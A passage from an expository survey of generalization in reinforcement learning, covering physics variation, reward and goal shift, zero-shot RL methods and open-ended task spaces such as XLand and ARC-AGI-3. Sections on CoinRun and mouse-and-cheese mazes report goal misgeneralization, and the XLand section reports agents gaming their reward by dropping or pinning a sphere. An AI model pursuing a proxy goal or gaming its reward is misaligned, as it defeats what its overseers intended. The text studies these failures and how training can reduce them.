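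How the agent receives the parameters also matters. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. If the parameters are only part of the observation, the model has to retain them while generating experience, because it receives no observations then. They instead fed the parameters into every step of the model's predictions, and into the policy and value function.

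They varied gravity together with pole length in CartPole, and gravity together with motor strength in Walker. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a specialist trained with similar parameters:

| Agent | CartPole from images: both inside the range | One outside | Both outside | Walker from measurements: both inside the range | One outside | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
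| Trained on default values only | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Randomized, parameters hidden | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Parameters added to the observation | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Parameters built into the model | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Randomization helped everywhere. Building in the parameters helped further in CartPole, but the agent with hidden parameters extrapolated best in Walker. Averaged over all experiments, the agent with built-in parameters did best both inside and outside the trained range, partly because it did best in Walker when only one parameter varied and it saw measurements.

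The very low CartPole scores come mainly from the use of images. When agents received numerical measurements of the cart and pole instead, even the one trained only on default values scored 0.95 with both parameters outside the range. The physics had changed just as much, so the image-based agent probably struggled to recognize a pole of unfamiliar length. When shown a pole longer than any in training, the model with parameters in the observation redrew it at the longest length seen in training. The model with built-in parameters drew it longer than that, but still too short.

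### Inferring the parameters from recent history

Knowing the exact parameters can make an agent worse at extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine et al., 2025) trained policies to race about 400 cars in the game Gran Turismo 7 and tested them on about 100 others. The test cars were the fifth of all the cars that were most unusual in features such as mass, width, weight distribution and wheel size. This is extrapolation in a loose sense, since a car can have an unusual combination of features even if each one lies within the trained range.

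Their method, SPARC, trains two policies at once. An expert policy sees the car's true parameters, which a small network compresses into a code *z*. A second policy sees only the last 50 observations and actions, and a network estimates the code from them. Training reduces the squared error

(*z* − *ẑ*)²

where *ẑ* is the estimate. At test time only the second policy drives, so it needs no parameters. An earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), finishes training the expert before it starts on the estimator.

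The scores below are lap times divided by those of the game's built-in driver in the same car, so lower is better. A car that fails to finish a lap scores 2.

| Policy | Grand Valley: trained cars | Unseen cars | Nürburgring: trained cars | Unseen cars | Catalunya: trained cars | Unseen cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.993 | 1.064 | 1.020 | 1.175 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
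| Observation and recent history | 0.990 | 1.083 | 0.998 | 1.120 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| RMA | 1.005 | 1.056 | 1.109 | 1.300 | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 1.025 | 1.120 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| True parameters, no history | 0.988 | 1.135 | 0.980 | 1.118 | 0.928 | 1.135 |

The policy given the true parameters was the fastest on cars seen in training at all three tracks, but the slowest on unseen cars at Grand Valley and Catalunya. At Catalunya it failed to finish with about 15 percent of the unseen cars, though its completed laps were only slightly slower than those of the other policies. One likely reason is that an unusual car's parameters have values unlike any the network had learned to use. The policy also had no history to use instead.

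SPARC finished laps with the most unseen cars overall, but its advantage in speed was small. At the Nürburgring, it effectively tied with the policy that simply received the recent history, and at Catalunya that policy was faster.

A second experiment tested extrapolation more strictly. The policies trained on one car whose engine power and mass each varied between 75 and 125 percent of normal, then drove it with both varying between 50 and 150 percent. Outside the trained range, SPARC was the fastest, scoring 0.991 (lower is faster) against 0.996 for the policy given the true parameters and 1.000 for RMA. RMA had the most trouble with light, powerful cars, the same direction in which the cart example fails badly.

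*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* introduced the Actuator Inversion Benchmark (AIB). In some AIB tasks, a hidden switch reverses the effect of every action or swaps two controls. A policy without memory can't do well in both settings unless it receives the switch's setting as input. Other AIB tasks vary only continuous quantities such as gravity and motor strength.

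The study's own method summarizes recent experience in eight numbers. A hypernetwork turns these into the weights of a small extra layer shared by the policy, the value function and a model of the dynamics. Because weights multiply their inputs, changing a weight's sign can reverse the policy's response, which is necessary when a motor is reversed. The hypernetwork learns only from errors in predicting the next state. When the researchers also let the policy's training signal update it, returns fell to nearly zero.

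These are interquartile means on a scale from 0 to 1. The first group of tasks varies smooth quantities, and in the second the best action can reverse or swap:

| Tasks | Test | Domain randomization | True parameters added | Shared hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth changes | Interpolation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Smooth changes | Extrapolation | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Reversals and swaps | Interpolation | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
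| Reversals and swaps | Extrapolation | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

For extrapolation across all the tasks, the study reports average gains of 58.1 percent over domain randomization and 11.5 percent over adding the true parameters. On the smooth tasks alone, the gains are 7.3 and 5.4 percent. Training includes both settings of each switch, so extrapolation in the tasks with switches involves new masses or arm lengths but no new kinds of reversal.

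Much of the hypernetwork's 58.1 percent gain over domain randomization comes from having any information about the context. In extrapolation across all tasks, the hypernetwork scored 0.68 and domain randomization 0.43. The policy given the true parameters scored 0.61, as did a recurrent agent, which can infer the context from memory. The hypernetwork's 11.5 percent gain over these two is therefore a better measure of what the new design adds.

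Whether a test counts as extrapolation can depend on what the agent observes. *Before We Adapt*, a study of agents that keep meeting new conditions, trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms. In this study, a change of "physical context" is a new layout or location, and the rules of movement stay the same. The study measures errors in predicting the next step rather than returns. Models that received the agent's coordinates became less accurate in other rooms, especially when the coordinates were far outside the trained range. Models that received distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable. Moving a room changes its coordinates but not the distances to its walls, so the same test is extrapolation for models given coordinates and close to interpolation for models given distances.

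### When the test itself is harder

Changing a parameter can also lower the best return any agent could achieve. A robot with very weak motors may be unable to walk fast, and a pendulum may be too heavy to lift. Benjamins and colleagues warn that some settings can become impossible. A lower score in such a setting doesn't mean the agent failed to generalize.

Prasanna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each agent with a specialist and with random play:

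scaled score = (agent − random) / (specialist − random)

Suppose an agent scores 900 with a normal load and 600 with a heavy one. If a specialist scores 950 and random play scores 50 with the normal load, the agent's scaled score is 0.94. If the specialist scores 620 and random play scores 20 with the heavy load, the agent's scaled score is 0.97. The agent's raw score is 300 points lower with the heavy load, but it is slightly closer to the specialist's. The method relies on good specialists, and Prasanna and colleagues had to use the specialist for the nearest setting when they had none for the exact one.

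Dividing lap times by those of the built-in driver, as Grooten and colleagues did, takes less compute. This adjusts for slow cars, but the built-in driver may also struggle with an unusual car, which would make the policy look better than it is.

AIB scales returns with the same bounds for every context of a task, so its scores don't adjust for how hard each context is. In one of its walking tasks, gravity and motor strength vary. Eight quite different methods scored between 849 and 918 out of 1,000 in interpolation, and between 546 and 591 in extrapolation. The similar scores suggest that much of the drop comes from harder conditions, although confirming this would require specialist agents trained in those conditions. Comparing two methods on the same test contexts is still fair.

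IntersectionZoo uses real intersections rather than invented ones. Saving fuel is harder where lanes are short, so an invented set with too many short lanes would make the task look harder than it is in real cities.

### From simulation to a real robot

A robot trained in simulation and then used in the real world faces many of these changes at once. Its designers don't know the exact friction of the floor or the strength of each motor, and the simulator leaves out some effects. Domain randomization helps if the simulated range includes the real values. Giving the policy the true parameters requires someone to measure them.

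A policy that infers physical parameters from recent history doesn't need them to be measured. RMA, originally a method for legged robots, trained a policy in simulation that then controlled a real four-legged robot. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that policies which learn the context from history have recently generalized on real robots too. These policies can also update their estimate when conditions change partway through a task, for instance when a delivery robot steps from pavement onto grass.

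An update to Gran Turismo changed the game's physics in ways Grooten and colleagues did not know. This gave them a problem similar to running SPARC on a real robot, which they did not try. They tested policies trained before the update in the new version without further training. The policy with the true parameters, which described the car but not the new physics, failed to finish laps with about 10 percent of the unseen cars. SPARC, which could detect the combined effect of the car and the new physics from how the car responded, failed with fewer than 5 percent.

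## Why benchmarks rarely vary the goal or the reward

Benchmarks change the reward about as rarely as they change the physics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 20 vary the reward, and none varies the reward alone:

| What varies | Environments | Environments that vary nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| State | 42 | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 1 |

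These counts come from the survey's text, and its table differs slightly. In the text, the Real-World RL suite is the only environment that varies just the dynamics, but in the table it also varies the state and the reward. About 22 environments in the table vary the reward and about 44 vary the state, including all of those that vary the reward.

The census predates 2023. Since then, *OGBench* (Park, Frans et al., 2024) has added a large suite of goal-reaching tasks, and *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) has fixed an older robot-arm benchmark.

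Kirk and colleagues say benchmarks rarely vary the goal or the reward partly because doing so takes more work. A designer can fairly easily rearrange objects or change how a simulator draws them. A new reward may take only a line of code, but the designer must also decide how the agent will find out about it.

### Telling the agent which goal counts

An agent stands in a corridor with a red door at one end and a blue door at the other. In half of the episodes, opening the red door earns 1 and opening the blue door earns 0. In the other half, the rewards are the other way round. The corridor always looks the same, and opening either door ends the episode. If the agent chooses the red door with probability *p*, its average return is

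½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

The result is the same for every *p*. No policy is optimal in both contexts, so the benchmark violates the principle of unchanged optimality. It also can't distinguish good agents from bad ones, because a perfect learner and an agent that picks doors at random both average ½ in training and testing.

Memory helps less here than it does with hidden friction. A robot can work out the friction from how far it slides, but it can only discover a hidden goal by earning or missing a reward. An agent that remembered its rewards could walk back from a wrong door and try the other one if the episode continued, but in this corridor the episode ends at the first door the agent chooses.

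Irpan and Song propose an informal rule that the policy should get all the information it needs to choose the best action. For a changing reward, that means describing the goal to the agent in some format:

| Format | In the corridor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | A picture of the agent at the blue door | Covers only goals that consist of reaching a state |
| One-hot label | (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue | Carries no information about a goal absent from training |
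| Language | "Open the blue door" | The agent must also understand the words |
| Reward samples | A list of positions with the reward at each | Someone must supply data labelled with the new reward |

The goal's format then affects the test result. Suppose the test adds a green door. With one-hot labels, the agent needs a third input for green. That input was always zero in training, so training never adjusted its weights, and the agent's response to "green" is arbitrary even if it can open any door. An agent that follows written instructions, as in BabyAI, might succeed if it had learned the word "green" from other tasks.

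### The moved coin

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when nothing about the goal is hidden. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every training level, the coin was in its usual place at the right-hand end, and collecting it earned 10 points. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random place the agent could reach.

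Moving the coin is a state shift, since the coin still earns the same reward. But it separates reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, two goals that had always coincided in training. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and argue that goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous because a capable agent can do more harm in pursuit of a wrong goal.

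The standard CoinRun test could not have revealed the problem, because the coin is at the right-hand end of its test levels too. A policy that looks for the coin and an equally skilful one that runs right get the same test score and the same generalization gap. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. These agents had trained on ten times as many levels as Procgen agents typically need to close the gap, so they would probably have appeared to generalize well on the standard test.

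The agents might have learned to run right, or they might have learned to seek the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the agent's value function, which training uses to judge the policy's actions, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

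When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often, and more randomization helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and its agent could find coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese near the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the area where the cheese could appear before agents stopped relying on location.

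The success rate alone is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, a baseline agent collected 55.5 percent of the randomly placed coins, and the normally trained agent collected about 59 percent, only 3.63 percentage points more. The study suggests that this small advantage could come from getting stuck or killed less often, rather than from being better at finding coins. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism of Langosco and colleagues, who formally define goal-directed behaviour but not how low the reward must be to count as a failure.

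The follow-up's own method raised the success rate to 71.7 percent. Its agent first explored 50 of the changed levels without reward information, so the result isn't strictly zero-shot.

### How often training must separate two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few training levels where the goals lead to different behaviour may not be enough to remove the ambiguity.

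Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share *α* of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly is still optimal in all the other levels, so its average return is at most *α* below the best possible. If *α* is 0.01, a training run that stops 0.01 short of the optimum may have produced this policy, and the training score won't show it.

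Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of grid maze. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The second maze, which had keys and chests, also needed about 10 percent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

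They also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A second program looks for high-regret levels and makes the agent train on them more often. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods trained the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

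The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests environment, one version that estimated it from past episodes did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separates the goals, the second program has no such level to select, and it can help only if it can also edit levels in a way that moves the cheese.

When training leaves the goal ambiguous, the network and its training history influence which goal the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had generalized by colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring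 in small mazes, then had them choose between objects in 276 different pairs. Both studies used convolutional networks, so the preference must depend on finer details than the type of network, such as the particular shapes and colours.

The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young fitted a single score for each object to an agent's choices on some pairs, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Agents that had trained on one goal and then another continued to favour features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them.

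Not every failure with a moved goal is goal misgeneralization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that an agent trained on a MiniGrid task with the goal always in the top right corner got stuck when the goal or the nearby lava moved. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck better fits Langosco and colleagues' description of a capability failure.

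### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) does vary the reward. It has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object on a target. Each task has its own reward function, and the positions of objects and targets vary. All the tasks use the same actions, and every observation is a list of 39 numbers, so one policy can attempt them all.

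The benchmark includes several tests:

| Test | Training | Evaluation | How the agent learns the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 and MT50 | 10 or 50 tasks | The same tasks | A one-hot label and the target position |
| ML1 | One task with 50 arrangements of object and target | 50 new arrangements | By practising |
| ML10 and ML45 | 10 or 45 tasks | 5 new tasks | By practising |

None of these is a zero-shot test, because the first pair evaluates agents on their training tasks and the others allow practice. In McLean and colleagues' version, the agent gets ten practice episodes before they score it. It needs the practice because, as in the two-door corridor, an agent that doesn't know the target has to find it by trial and error. The new tasks in ML10 and ML45 also involve different objects, so a low score could reflect trouble with the reward, the object or both.

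Different rewards are also hard to compare. If the reward is up to 1,200 points per step in one task and up to 10 in another, the first task dominates the average return. A generalization gap between tasks with different rewards may therefore mean little, although Kirk and colleagues note that it can still be used to compare algorithms. Meta-World instead reports how often the agent completes the task, which puts every task on the same scale but doesn't measure partial progress.

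Reward scales can affect what an agent learns even if the final score ignores them. Meta-World's original rewards for picking up and placing an object started slightly below zero and reached about 1,200 on success. An undocumented update replaced them with rewards between 0 and 10, and researchers went on comparing results from the two versions. McLean and colleagues trained five multi-task methods with both sets of rewards. These are the success rates of two of them on MT10, in percent:

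| Method | Published score | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE leads soft modularization by 17 points in the published figures. MOORE's published score came from the new rewards, while soft modularization's closely matches its result under the original rewards. When both methods use the same rewards, soft modularization leads by 10 points with the original rewards and by about 2 with the new ones. Every multi-task method that McLean and colleagues tested did better with the new rewards, probably because the value function is easier to learn when rewards have similar scales across tasks.

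### Goals as target states

OGBench avoids the problem of scale by defining every task as reaching a given state. It has eight types of environment, including walking, handling objects and drawing, with 85 datasets of recorded behaviour. The agent learns from these recordings, without rewards or further practice, and then receives a goal to reach.

Each OGBench environment comes with five evaluation goals. Some researchers turn these into five separate tasks, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026). For each task, they fix one goal, label the recorded data with rewards for reaching it, and train an agent for that goal alone. This is useful for comparing algorithms that learn from recorded data, but the goal no longer changes between training and testing. An "OGBench score" therefore doesn't necessarily measure whether one agent can pursue many goals.

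Many rewards are also hard to express as a single target state. "Reach the blue door" is easy to express this way, but "keep moving at two metres per second" and "reach the door and stay off the grass" are not.

### Supplying the reward after training

Research on "zero-shot RL", in which the agent trains before it knows the reward, allows a much wider range of rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for a family of MDPs that share states, actions, dynamics and starting distribution and differ only in the reward. Once the agent receives a reward function, it must act well without further training or planning.

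One method uses successor features. The designer or a network describes each step by a list of features *φ*. The successor features *ψ* of a policy are the totals it can expect from now on, with later steps counting for less:

*ψ*(*s*, *a*) = the expected value of *φ*₀ + *γφ*₁ + *γ*²*φ*₂ + …

This is the formula for the return with features in place of rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights *w*, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of its successor features:

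*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*

In the two-door corridor, let the features be "opens the red door" and "opens the blue door". The agent is one step from the red door and two steps from the blue one, and *γ* is 0.9.

| Policy | Successor features | Value if only red pays 1 | Value if only blue pays 1 | Value if red pays 0.5 and blue pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red door | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
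| Go to the blue door | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent can learn the successor features before it knows any rewards. Once it is given the reward weights, it calculates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value. If it has stored several policies, it picks the action with the highest value under any of them.

If the agent receives reward samples instead of weights, it can estimate the weights by linear regression. This fails if the features leave out something the reward depends on. For example, both features are zero in the middle of the corridor, so no weights can represent a reward for standing there.

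Forward-backward representations avoid choosing the features in advance. Let *m*(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) measure how much a policy will visit a later state *s*⁺ after taking action *a* in state *s*, relative to how common *s*⁺ is in the training data. The method learns two networks whose outputs multiply to give this quantity:

*m*(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺)

Here *z* is a list of numbers that selects one policy from a large family. The value of an action is the average of *m* times the reward over the states in the data. Since *F* doesn't depend on *s*⁺, it can come out of the average:

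*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*ᵣ, where *z*ᵣ = the average of *B*(*s*⁺) × *r*(*s*⁺)

Training makes each policy *z* choose the actions with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. To handle a new reward, the agent computes *z*ᵣ from reward samples and uses the policy with *z* = *z*ᵣ. In theory this works for any reward, but real networks only approximate *m*. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a grid of 104 squares, small enough to calculate every error. The methods had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources, such as poorly fitted rewards or inaccurate predictions of future states.

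*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict its own later internal representations under many policies. These predictions serve as successor features, and the agent finds the weights for a new reward by regression. On 65 tasks from 13 datasets, including some from OGBench, TD-JEPA matched or beat earlier zero-shot methods, especially when the agent learned from images.

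These results concern reward shift only. The robot's body, the floor and the kind of images it sees are the same in the test as in the training data. An agent could handle all 65 rewards and still fall over if its legs became heavier or a video appeared in the background. Procgen has the opposite limitation, since its levels change but the goal of each game stays the same.

Reward samples can also leave the goal ambiguous. Suppose the features are "at the coin" and "at the right-hand end", and the coin is worth 1. If every sample comes from a standard CoinRun level, where the coin is at the right-hand end, the two features always have the same value, like the controller's two inputs in the example of observational overfitting. The smallest weights that fit the samples are ½ each, so the agent would value reaching the end of the level as much as reaching a coin elsewhere. A single sample from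 a level with the coin in the middle would correct the weights to 1 and 0.

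## Open-ended and compositional task spaces

Some benchmarks vary the goal along with almost everything else. Their designers write a task grammar, which is a list of parts, such as objects, relations and rules, and a way to combine them into complete tasks. Each combination is one context. Because the choices multiply, a short grammar can produce more tasks than any agent could play. The researcher also knows which parts each task contains, which can't be read from a Procgen seed.

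### How a small grammar multiplies

Suppose a grammar has 12 objects: a cube, a sphere, a pyramid and a slab, each in black, purple or yellow. A goal consists of one or two conditions, and each condition is either to hold one object or to place two objects together. Each task also has a rule that turns two particular objects into another object when they touch.

| Part | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
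| Conditions | 12 objects to hold + 66 pairs to place together | 78 |
| Goals | 78 single conditions + 3,003 pairs of conditions | 3,081 |
| Rules | 66 touching pairs × 12 possible results | 792 |
| Layouts | Chosen for this example | 1,000 |
| Tasks | 3,081 × 792 × 1,000 | About 2.4 billion |

An agent that trains on a million random tasks sees about one in 2,440 of the possible tasks, so a random test task is almost certainly new. But the agent has trained on each goal about 325 times and each rule about 1,260 times. Only the combination is new, and it may not require new behaviour, so a huge task space doesn't guarantee a hard test.

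### New combinations and longer tasks

Kirk and colleagues borrow several terms from research on language to describe what such a test can measure. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules in new ways. Productivity is the ability to handle cases longer or larger than any in training. In a block-stacking task, an agent shows systematicity by building a new arrangement and productivity by stacking more blocks than it did in training.

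Combinatorial interpolation tests systematicity. In the grammar above, a researcher could remove every training goal that combines holding the yellow sphere with placing two cubes together, while keeping each condition in other goals. Extrapolation along an ordered factor, such as the number of conditions, tests productivity. For example, the agent could train on goals with at most two conditions and be tested on the 76,076 possible goals with three.

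Scores can fall on longer tasks without a failure of productivity. If an agent meets each condition 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 81 percent of two-condition goals and 73 percent of three-condition goals. Only a score clearly below 73 percent on three-condition goals would suggest that the extra length itself is a problem.

### Following instructions in BabyAI

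BabyAI, a grid-world platform from 2018, gives the agent each task as an instruction, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball". The agent sees the squares near it. The instructions use a small artificial subset of English, which can join simple commands with words such as "and" and "then". Levels range in difficulty from a single room with one object to sequences of commands across several rooms.

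BabyAI gives the agent one attempt at each mission, so the evaluation is zero-shot. However, the standard test missions come from the same generator as the training missions, and the platform is mainly meant to measure how much data an agent needs to learn the instruction language. Kirk and colleagues list BabyAI among the environments that combine a generator with factors the researcher can control. A researcher can therefore make the test stricter by holding out chosen combinations of words, or by training on short instructions and testing on long ones.

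### Generated games in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a much larger task space set in a simulated 3D world. Each task combines a world, a game and up to two other players. The world fixes the terrain and starting positions. The game gives each player a goal made of conditions such as holding a sphere, standing on a floor of a certain colour or seeing an opponent. A goal can include several options, and a player earns reward by meeting any one of them.

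There are more than 10¹⁶ possible terrains of 9 by 9 tiles. With three options of three conditions each, drawn from about 200 conditions, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games. This count includes only games with different reward functions, because two differently worded goals can be equivalent. For example, "see a purple sphere or don't see one" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one" are both always satisfied.

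The agent receives its own goal and a first-person image, but not its reward or the other players' goals. It earns one point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. A new task can bring a state shift and a reward shift. It can also bring a dynamics shift, because the other players are part of the environment from the agent's point of view.

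The main test set has 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each played with seven sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of them. Stooke and colleagues traced the failures to tasks that a human couldn't solve either, such as making an uncooperative opponent pick up an object. Earning some reward is a low standard, though, because the agent only has to satisfy the goal for a single step.

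The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on these. No policy can earn more than 900, so this is at least 65 percent of the best possible average. Both tests were zero-shot, but in separate experiments the team fine-tuned the agent on new tasks for 100 million steps, which raised its scores considerably.

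Hand-written tasks also make it easier to see how an agent earns its reward. In one task, the agent must keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. An earlier agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning points while it fell. The final agent often pinned the sphere against a wall and collected points for the rest of the episode.

Another task resembles rock-paper-scissors. The opponent always tries to hold the yellow sphere, so the agent could earn reward by holding the purple one. The final agent stole the yellow sphere instead, which also earned reward, and neither agent deliberately sought the purple one. A good score on this task therefore doesn't show that the agent worked out everything its goal implied.

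### What normalized scores hide

As in Meta-World, raw returns from different tasks in XLand aren't comparable. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by the score of the best mixture of trained agents they had for that goal. The final agent's median normalized score was 112 percent, which was possible because the agents used for comparison might have been far from optimal.

Normalizing by the return of the best known agents hides how far those agents are from the best possible return. Suppose the best possible return is 600 in two tasks, but the best known agents earn 500 in one and 60 in the other. A new agent that earns 450 and 54 gets a normalized score of 0.9 in both, although it earns 75% of the best possible return in the first task and only 9% in the second.

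Averaging the normalized scores would hide failures as well. An agent that scores 0.8 on every task has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on 80 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest. The team reported scores at every percentile from the worst task to the median to distinguish such agents. At the 10th percentile, the consistent agent scores 0.8 and the other scores 0. XLand's final agent scored 0.82 at that percentile, so its high median did not hide a large group of failures. Percentiles still depend on how often each kind of task appears in the test set, and they don't show which tasks the agent failed.

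### Several trials in AdA and XLand-MiniGrid

XLand's successor added rules under which objects can change or disappear when they touch, and the agent may have to discover these rules by experiment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent that uses its memory to learn across trials of a task without updating its network weights.

The team tested AdA on 30 hand-written held-out tasks, giving it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials and reporting its score on the last one. Only the single-trial result is strictly zero-shot, since with 13 trials the agent has had 12 unscored practice attempts. AdA and human players both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans, especially over the first few trials.

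Even a perfect agent may need those trials if the rule is hidden. Suppose only one of four objects produces the target, and each trial allows one attempt. No agent can succeed more than 25 percent of the time on its first trial, but an agent that remembers its failures will always succeed on its fourth. The single-trial score measures how well the agent acts before it knows the rule, and later scores measure how quickly it learns.

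Kirk and colleagues note that XLand is not open source. XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source library from 2023, implements the idea in a two-dimensional grid that runs quickly on graphics processors. It combines goals with rules for transforming objects and includes ready-made collections of up to millions of tasks. Agents usually get repeated trials at the same task, as AdA did, so the usual score measures fast adaptation rather than zero-shot generalization. Because the goals and rules are explicit, researchers can also hold out whole types of goals or rules from training.

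### Physics puzzles in Kinetix

*Kinetix* (2024) generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. The machine the agent controls and the obstacles around it vary, so the puzzles combine state shift with dynamics shift. The agent may have to get a vehicle over a barrier in one level and push a ball with an arm in another.

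Agents train on randomly generated levels and then attempt hand-designed levels without further training, so this part of the evaluation is zero-shot. The project also studies fine-tuning on individual levels, which is not zero-shot. The hand-designed levels can also reveal when an agent relies on a pattern in the generated levels, as the CoinRun agents did when they learned to run right.

### Showing that a task is new

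Researchers have several ways to separate test tasks from training tasks in a large space:

| Method | What it keeps out of training | What can still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The exact test tasks | Every part, and nearly identical tasks |
| Held-out combinations | Chosen pairings of parts | Each part by itself |
| Held-out rules or goal types | A whole kind of part | A similar rule that needs the same behaviour |
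| Minimum distance | Tasks that a formula rates as similar | Tasks that look different but need the same skill |
| Hand-designed tasks | Tasks that people wrote for the test | Generated tasks that happen to resemble them |

XLand used both a distance measure and hand-designed tasks. Its training process adjusted to scores on a separate validation set, from which Stooke and colleagues removed all games and worlds within a certain distance of the test set. They defined the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which exactly one of them gives a reward, where a situation specifies whether each condition is true or false.

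The goals "hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere while seeing the opponent" involve two conditions that can each be true or false, which gives four situations. The rewards differ in only one, where the agent holds the sphere but can't see the opponent, so the distance between the goals is 1/4. "Hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the purple sphere" differ in two of four situations, so their distance is 1/2. Yet swapping the colours requires almost the same behaviour, while keeping an opponent in view is an additional skill. A large distance in reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has to do anything new.

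The Capture the Flag result has a similar limit. The agent had trained on 700,000 games, none of them Capture the Flag, but XLand's generated games include picking up objects, taking them to a floor and dealing with opponents. Its success is therefore good evidence of systematicity but weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kind of rule.

A different test of novelty compares solutions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, tested whether one program could solve two of its games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. If each game needs a 200-line program and a single 200-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This test comes closer to measuring shared skill than comparing rewards or images does, but the result depends on how cleverly someone writes the shared program.

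### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI agents can learn new games as efficiently as people. Human designers write each game instead of sampling it from a grammar (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and receives no instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. Later levels of a game combine ideas from earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and were designed to share few mechanics with them.

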